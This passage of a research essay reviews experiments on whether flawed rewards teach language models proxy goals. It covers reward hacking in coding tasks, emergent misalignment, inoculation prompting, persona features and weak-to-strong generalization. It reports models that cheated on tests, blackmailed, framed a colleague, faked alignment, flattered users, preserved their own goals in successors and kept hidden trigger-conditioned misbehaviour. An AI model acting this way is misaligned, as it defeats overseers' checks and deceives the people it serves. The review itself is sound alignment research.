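A second group of experiments is closer to the argument because the models learn from a reward that is actually flawed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments that allowed reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned.

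Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by exiting the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The prompt hinted at both tricks.

The researchers then gave the model opportunities to misbehave outside programming. In one scenario, it could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. An automated auditor also held conversations with the model based on 101 other scenarios, and a judge scored each conversation on eight kinds of misconduct. The overall score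 was the average of these eight ratings and the results of the first two scenarios.

Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and the five runs had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

A change to the training prompt, called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the spread. In some runs, researchers told the model in the prompt that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had not.

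The results do not hold everywhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe a replication at the UK AI Security Institute in which models learned to cheat consistently but became broadly misaligned only some of the time. Jose and Stastny add that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in this replication.

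The cheating itself fits the argument well. The developers supposedly wanted the model to solve the problem, but they rewarded it for passing tests, and it learned to pass tests. But this was an extreme case, because an honest solution never earned the reward. The argument is mainly about human ratings that are usually right. These experiments do not show what happens when only one reward in twenty is wrong.

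### A character type or a proxy goal

A goal of passing tests explains the cheating, but not why the model would frame a colleague, since that does not help it pass tests. A character who cheats whenever cheating benefits it might do both. The model may therefore have learned what kind of agent it is rather than what outcome to pursue.

Inoculation prompting supports this reading, though not decisively. The model still cheats during training, but the prompt permits it, so the cheating no longer suggests that the model is dishonest. However, the prompt also makes passing the tests the instructed goal, so the model could simply be learning to follow instructions.

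Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments is harder to explain by a goal. They trained Llama on about 19,000 artificial documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When the model later learned to cheat, it also appealed to consequences much more often in answers to ethical questions. Without the documents, learning to cheat had no meaningful effect on its ethical answers. Judging actions by their consequences does not help a program pass its tests. The model picked up the ethical view with the cheating only because the documents had linked the two.

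Studies of models' internal features also suggest that characters are involved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into simpler features. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly pushed the model towards misalignment was most active on pretraining texts that quote morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that ask the assistant to play a different character.

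In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17 and 35 per cent of each model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent after training on sound answers. Strengthening a single feature in a model trained on sound answers could raise the rate to 62 per cent, and weakening one in a misaligned model could reduce it to about 1 per cent.

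The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated these features. Stories about villains and accounts of domination or abuse were common near the top. This is a kind of data attribution, but it measures activation rather than influence, so it doesn't show which texts created the features. The documents are also only a stand-in for the models' training data, which is undisclosed.

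Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the web documents produced coherent misalignment. It raised the 27-billion-parameter model's misalignment to 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for artificial examples based on random documents. Fine-tuning on the web documents themselves did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers had turned them into questions and answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant role.

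Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil character. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, answers became less malicious as prompts got further from the training data, with distance measured in the original model's activations (an average correlation of −0.75). Models that had only been told to act evil showed almost no such pattern on average (−0.08), though their correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. But a character could also come out more strongly in situations that resemble its training, as people's habits do. The result is therefore compatible with a partial change of character, though it counts against a complete one.

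If the feature is a character type, emergent misalignment supports only part of the argument. It shows that narrow training can affect an abstract feature, but not that the model pursues a particular outcome because that outcome fits the training signal. Openly malicious answers are especially poor evidence that a model seeks approval, because an assistant that wanted high ratings would not tell a rater that it wanted to kill people.

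A character can still have goals. A model that took on the role of a power-hungry machine might competently seek power. That goal would come from stories about such machines in the pretraining data rather than from raters' mistakes, so examining the ratings would not reveal it.

### Emergent misalignment and model size

Emergent misalignment should increase with model size if it depends on abstract features and larger models have more of them. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They scored answers from 0 to 10 and measured how much worse each model did after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The table gives this difference for two training runs with different random seeds.

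| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | No emergent misalignment | No emergent misalignment |

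Only two of the open models were affected in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67. When the researchers fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

The correlation for code depends on the few largest models. Two of these are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the size of GPT-4o is a third-party estimate. The Qwen and DeepSeek models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting only those would change their size ranking. The two DeepSeek versions have the same number of parameters, but their gaps differ by a factor of two on average, so size cannot be the only cause of the gap.

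Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. For each kind, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, *r*, with the rate afterwards, *r*′:

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

Δ is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model deceived in 60 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 80 per cent after, Δ would be 0.5. The next table gives the average Δ over all behaviours and datasets.

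| Model | Parameters | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |

The rank correlation between size and Δ in this table is about −0.12. Comparisons within a family are more informative, because the models have more in common. The two Gemma 3 models have almost the same Δ, and the smaller Qwen3 model changed slightly more than the larger one.

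Some of these scores may be misleading. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may reflect damage rather than misalignment. The fine-tuning method may barely have reached the relevant parts of Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design. Each combination was trained only once. The benchmark includes no model above 70 billion parameters, so it cannot test whether the effect strengthens above 200 billion.

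Other evidence on size is mixed too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which, after medical fine-tuning, about 42 per cent of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 9 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version. They also cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned, though the result was not statistically significant.

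A related effect does grow steadily with model size. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that learn repeatedly from their own answers, with the word "Excellent" as a fixed cue. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each larger model showed a greater increase in compliance with harmful requests, while the smallest became slightly less compliant. Small models started out more compliant, which left less room for an increase. The researchers also attribute the trend to larger models' greater ability to use information in the prompt, which is different from learning a more abstract goal.

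Vetter and colleagues cite *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in small models, with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The Anthropic model whose influential texts mostly just shared words with the query was about the same size.

Emergent misalignment in small models has two possible explanations, and both weaken the argument. Recent small models may already have the abstract features it requires, perhaps because they train on more data than the 2023 model did. High-level proxy goals would then be possible in small models too, and the trend that Grosse and colleagues found would be of little use for predicting when the risk begins. Alternatively, the effect in small models may depend on something shallower, such as the format of the answers. In that case, emergent misalignment is not reliable evidence of abstraction,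 and the argument loses some of its best experimental support.

A weaker version of the argument could still be true. Size might affect how strongly a model learns an abstract feature in fine-tuning, even if small models can learn the feature too. The results for the largest models fit this version, but they need to be confirmed in families of models that differ only in size.

### Are the features really abstract?

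The best objection to the first premise, as applied to fine-tuning, is that format seems to matter as much as meaning. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions, keeping the content the same, and made similar changes to other datasets. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. If a model had learned only to give people harmful advice, it should have made no difference whether the training advice was written as sentences or as code.

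They also tested whether different datasets strengthen the same feature. From a model trained on insecure code, they extracted the direction in its activations that best separated misaligned from aligned behaviour. They removed this direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, when it should have fallen if both kinds of training had strengthened one general feature. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced misalignment to 1.3 per cent.

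These results rule out a single feature that works the same way after every kind of training, but they do not show that emergent misalignment depends only on surface matches. On average, almost half of the effect remained when the format changed, even though advice in ordinary sentences and a computer function share little wording. The distance that predicted how malicious an answer would be was also measured between activations, which can reflect meaning as well as form.

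*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a more specific warning about surface features. A few good examples seemed at first to cure a misaligned model almost instantly, mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. The researchers could still misalign and realign the model repeatedly after removing this difference, so length did not explain the misalignment itself.

### Does an imperfect signal favour an abstract proxy?

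The feature that fits a flawed signal may not be abstract. For example, the survey of reward hacking notes that if raters tend to prefer longer answers, a model can learn to write long answers regardless of quality. A large model could learn this as easily as a small one, which would leave less for a more abstract goal to explain.

Length, however, is easy to measure, so developers can correct for it. Correcting for the obvious surface cues leaves errors that are harder to describe, such as a preference for answers that sound expert. Only a more abstract feature could predict these errors. This reply works only if the errors share a cause, as in the earlier example of an assistant rated for honesty.

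Another objection is that a feature can predict the signal without training selecting it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 training steps. The models did not need the broad feature to learn most of the task, and stopping training early avoided it.

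Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give a partial reply in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. The two results are compatible if a model first learns the task narrowly and then uses a broader feature to reduce its loss further. A developer who kept training while the loss fell would then pass the safe stopping point. A narrow solution may still exist, because Zhang and colleagues searched only by changing the schedule.

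With medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39 per cent of the task on average, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90 per cent of what they had learned. Harmful medical advice is much closer in meaning to the test questions than insecure code is. A goal of winning approval might also appear early, since an assistant that learns from ratings gets evidence about what raters like in every conversation. But a capable model might also learn the task correctly despite its supervisors' errors, which would favour the intended goal.

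### Would tests miss the goal?

Besides rewording a test, developers can use situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy, as Jose and Stastny did with the trading assistant. The misalignment in their models was not hidden, and such tests found it.

Such tests work only for the differences that developers think of. For example, most studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions, averaged over all eight models, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Models trained on flawed mathematics also gave none, but their deception score rose by 0.31.

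Jose and Stastny found a more worrying gap between test results and later behaviour. They tried to protect Llama in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model described reward hacking favourably in all 11 tests of whether it had accepted this view, including debates, hostile prompts and questions about its own cheating. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the highest score without the documents. Part of the difference existed before the model learned to cheat, mainly in the blackmail scenario.

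The tests in that experiment measured a belief rather than a goal, but they show that a model can give consistent answers across many kinds of question while the associations that guide its later learning stay the same.

Emergent misalignment is a poor example of a goal that survives surface changes. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. In four models, the average score for malice on the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the tokens. A model with a high-level goal should behave more consistently.

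A goal learned over long training in many situations might be more stable than one learned from brief fine-tuning on a single task, but none of these experiments tests that. The evidence that models can learn abstract features from narrow training is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those features become stable goals.

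## The case that abstract generalisation makes high-level proxy goals less likely

More abstract generalisation could also make high-level proxy goals less likely. The intended goal is usually abstract, so a model that could only match surface features could never learn it. A larger model already has concepts such as honesty and care from pretraining text. If raters' mistakes are scattered, no single concept predicts them, so training should settle on the concept that fits all the other ratings. A model that learns more abstractly is more likely to have that concept.

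The first premise follows from what it means for a goal to be abstract. The other three come largely from *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020). Wentworth estimated that this route to a well-behaved AI had only about a 10 per cent chance of working in the short term.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth considers a system that first learns to predict a large body of data and then learns from human feedback. Predicting well would not by itself give the system a usable concept of what people value. For example, a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but nothing in it would identify which molecules make up a tree. Yet neural networks trained for prediction often develop internal representations of things like trees, such as a single neuron or a direction in their activations.

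His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. It summarises the information about a tree that matters to things far away, and the summary is almost the same whichever things those are. The exact position of each molecule in the bark makes no difference to an observer in the next field, so a predictor with limited capacity predicts better by keeping the summary and dropping the rest. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different systems will arrive at the same summaries. Wentworth thought it about 70 per cent likely that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

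The translation results for larger models fit this hypothesis, since a natural abstraction should not depend on language. But those results concern a statement about water and a refusal to be shut down, not values. People also disagree much more about what is good than about what is a tree, so values are a harder case. A narrower concept such as honesty is a better candidate for a natural abstraction.

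In the feedback stage, ratings are only a proxy for what people value. Wentworth hopes they are noisy enough that human values still fit them. A system with a simple representation of those values could then use it to predict the ratings, without ever learning that a model of the raters would predict them slightly better. The ratings would have to be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters behave, and Wentworth warns that there may be no such range. Even if the system has the representation, he puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent.

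### Surface proxies and abstract proxies

The argument works best against surface proxies such as "use cautious phrases". If an assistant's training conversations vary in wording and language, that proxy will fit the ratings badly. A model that can represent honesty, rather than only match words, can learn a goal that fits them better.

A model that can learn the intended task may still learn a proxy for it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score restaurant reviews. In the training data, the reviews with high scores were exactly those that mentioned ambience. The model came to rely on this link and was less accurate on test reviews where the link was reversed. The same model did better after training on data without the link, so it was able to learn the intended task. Abstract generalisation should make surface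 proxies less common, but only where the training data include enough cases in which the proxy and the intended task give different answers.

This argument does not extend to every kind of proxy. A model that can represent honesty can probably also represent what a rater will approve of. As the earlier calculation showed, errors that share a cause favour approval, while random errors favour neither goal. So even if the third premise is true, it only removes an advantage for approval. For the model to learn honesty instead, honesty needs some further advantage, such as a simpler representation in the model, and nobody has shown that it has one.

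### Whether strong models copy a weak supervisor's errors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested what a capable model learns from flawed labels. They used a small language model in place of the human rater. They fine-tuned it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

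A student that merely copied its supervisor would do no better than the supervisor. The researchers therefore measured how much of the gap the student closed:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. In a side experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that got 56.6 per cent of the images right. A stronger vision model scored 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels and 64.2 per cent when trained on AlexNet's labels. The stronger model trained on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's score and the ceiling, or about 42 per cent.

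The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table gives the results of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
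| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | Recovers less |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little or no improvement |

Larger students also agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did on examples it had labelled wrongly, even though training rewarded them for reproducing every label. This is the most direct evidence for the view that more capable learners are misled less by a supervisor's errors.

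But the students still copied some mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of its first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The student was evidently capable of much more on these tasks than ordinary training on the weak labels had brought out.

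Reward modelling, the last task in the table, is the closest to training on human approval, and it had the worst result. Its "correct" labels were themselves human preferences, so a perfect student would have learned to predict what raters like, which is the proxy in the honesty example. The poor result shows that large models do not easily recover a concept of human preference from a small model's labels, but not whether they would choose honesty over approval.

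In later theory, the strong model's performance still depends on its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. It also finds that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective, and advises against training too long on the teacher's labels.

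### Random errors and predictable errors

Raters' mistakes often share a cause. For example, people tend to prefer answers that sound confident or match their existing views. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the type of error while keeping the number of errors the same.

Researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions. One classifier, the supervisor, saw only some of the numbers in each representation. Another, the student, learned from the supervisor's labels but saw all the numbers, so it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels with some flipped at random, it became substantially more accurate than its labels.

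They then combined the two types of error by randomly flipping some of a supervisor's labels. The student did about as well as the supervisor had before the flips. It apparently filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the earlier calculation suggests.

In another test, the researchers added a sentence to each question saying whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The students recovered 0.2 per cent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 per cent without the sentence. The confidence term helped little. With it, the students recovered about 5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without the sentence. They had in effect learned to agree with an opinion stated in the prompt, even though they were capable of answering more accurately.

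Human errors may be closer to this last case than to random flips. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were not specifically trained to predict what small models say, which may have made the supervisors' mistakes unusually hard to copy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing.

The main difficulty for the opposing argument is that Wentworth's route requires a model that recognises human values in the ratings but not the raters' habits. More abstract learning should make both easier to recognise, and nobody seems to have measured which becomes easier first. If the habits do, a larger model would be more likely to learn the proxy.

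### Describing the flaw to the model

One reply is that developers can also identify and describe a shared cause. Inoculation prompting, which Jose and Stastny used on models that learned to cheat, relies on this. Developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leave that request out of the prompts in later use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When it was trained on the same answers but every prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, and often still in capitals.

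The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. This is consistent with the fact that tokens a model already expects produce small gradients. In a follow-up, they taught a smaller model that an assistant called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

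The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Telling GPT-4.1 during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three datasets, including one about odd tastes in art and music. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also worked. A very similar prompt that did not mention errors did not work, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

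An experiment by Wichers and colleagues is closer to the problem of approval. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on conversations in which a user proposed a solution to a maths problem and the assistant praised the user, then worked through the problem. The user was always right, so agreeing with the user and checking the solution led to the same verdict. The model became sycophantic and confirmed wrong solutions too.

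This result counts against the opposing argument, because the model learned the proxy even though the user's solutions contained no errors. The praise may have encouraged the model to learn it, and a larger model might have done better. Most training prompts stating that the user was correct reduced the sycophancy, but changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" in one of them made that prompt much less effective.

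Inoculation therefore works best when developers know what is wrong with the training signal and can find the right words for it. The two reinforcement-learning experiments on cheating also gave conflicting results for inoculation.

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

A model can also learn the intended behaviour with an exception. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

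The errors in this dataset shared a cause, fish, and the model behaved badly only in situations that resembled it. The model is similar to an assistant that is honest except when a rater cannot check. Such a model has not adopted a new goal that applies in every situation, but ordinary tests would miss the problem.

Inoculated models can have hidden exceptions too. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers when asked about its name. The inoculated model almost never made the claim when the instruction was absent, but made it nearly every time when the instruction was present. It also often claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt any unexpected characters, although the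 rate varied widely between training runs.

If a model has learned the condition for a behaviour abstractly, an instruction with the opposite meaning should not trigger that behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a newly coined word in the training prompts and found that prompts negating the instruction often still brought out misaligned behaviour. This suggests that the word's presence mattered more than what the prompt said about it.

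But shared words do not fully explain these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a trigger's strength depends on how close its activations are to those for the inoculation prompt, and that this closeness predicted strength better than textual similarity did. Activations can reflect form as well as meaning, so the result does not show that the condition is abstract, but it does make simple word matching a less likely explanation.

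Misalignment was less common when the model trained on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. After training on its own wrong answers, the model showed no misalignment under prompts that were similar in form to the inoculation prompt or opposite in meaning. The exact inoculation prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers.

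### Having a concept and acting on it

The opposing argument also assumes that a model with the right concept will use it, but a model can represent honesty without being honest, just as it can represent flattery without flattering anyone.

Burns and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their student models. A simple classifier that read the answers from a large model's activations was right 72 per cent of the time on average. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels, a new classifier trained on correct answers was right 78 per cent of the time, noticeably more often than the fine-tuned model itself. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, but the model did not fully use them.

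The usual reply is that fine-tuning needs only to connect the assistant to a concept the model already has, and that pretraining can make the right connection more likely. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the second claim in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile machines. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly.

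They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model could design its successor either to follow its developers' goals or to secretly preserve the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

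| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models were trained on a great deal of human writing about honesty and care, so a lack of those concepts cannot easily explain the differences. The text instead changed the models' predictions about how an AI would behave. The effect of the good examples also carried over to the textbook scenarios, which suggests that the models learned something broader than how to act in the particular situations in the documents.

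The experiment supports the 2023 finding that stories about machines influence what a model says as an AI assistant. Its evidence is more direct, because Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text.

Part of the effect remained after the models received the same fine-tuning. When a prompt asked them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, so bad examples do not simply produce bad behaviour.

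The evidence is a limited test of goals. A choice between two written options shows what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model would do in a long task. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, all of the same size, without reinforcement learning. Adding good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned the models on harmful data.

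*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, proposes an explanation of how concepts from pretraining become an assistant's behaviour. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A forum version of the post compares the language model to an actor or author. Anthropic recommends adding positive examples of AI characters to training data, which fits the results of Tice and colleagues. Anthropic develops such models itself, and it describes the account as a mental model it has found useful.

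If the account is right, training could select an honest character from pretraining text rather than build honesty from ratings alone. That character's honesty would already apply to situations that no rater had seen. But pretraining text also contains flatterers and people who behave well only when someone is watching. Training on ratings with systematic errors could select one of these characters instead, and a more capable model could play any of them more convincingly. The account explains how a model might come to act on a concept, but not why that concept would be the intended one.

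In an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that rewarding an AI for lies or undetected cheating may give it bad motives that carry over to dangerous situations. But he considers it an open question which flaws in training lead to which behaviour. An AI that has learned to lie to its raters, for example, will not necessarily try to take over the world when it gets the chance.
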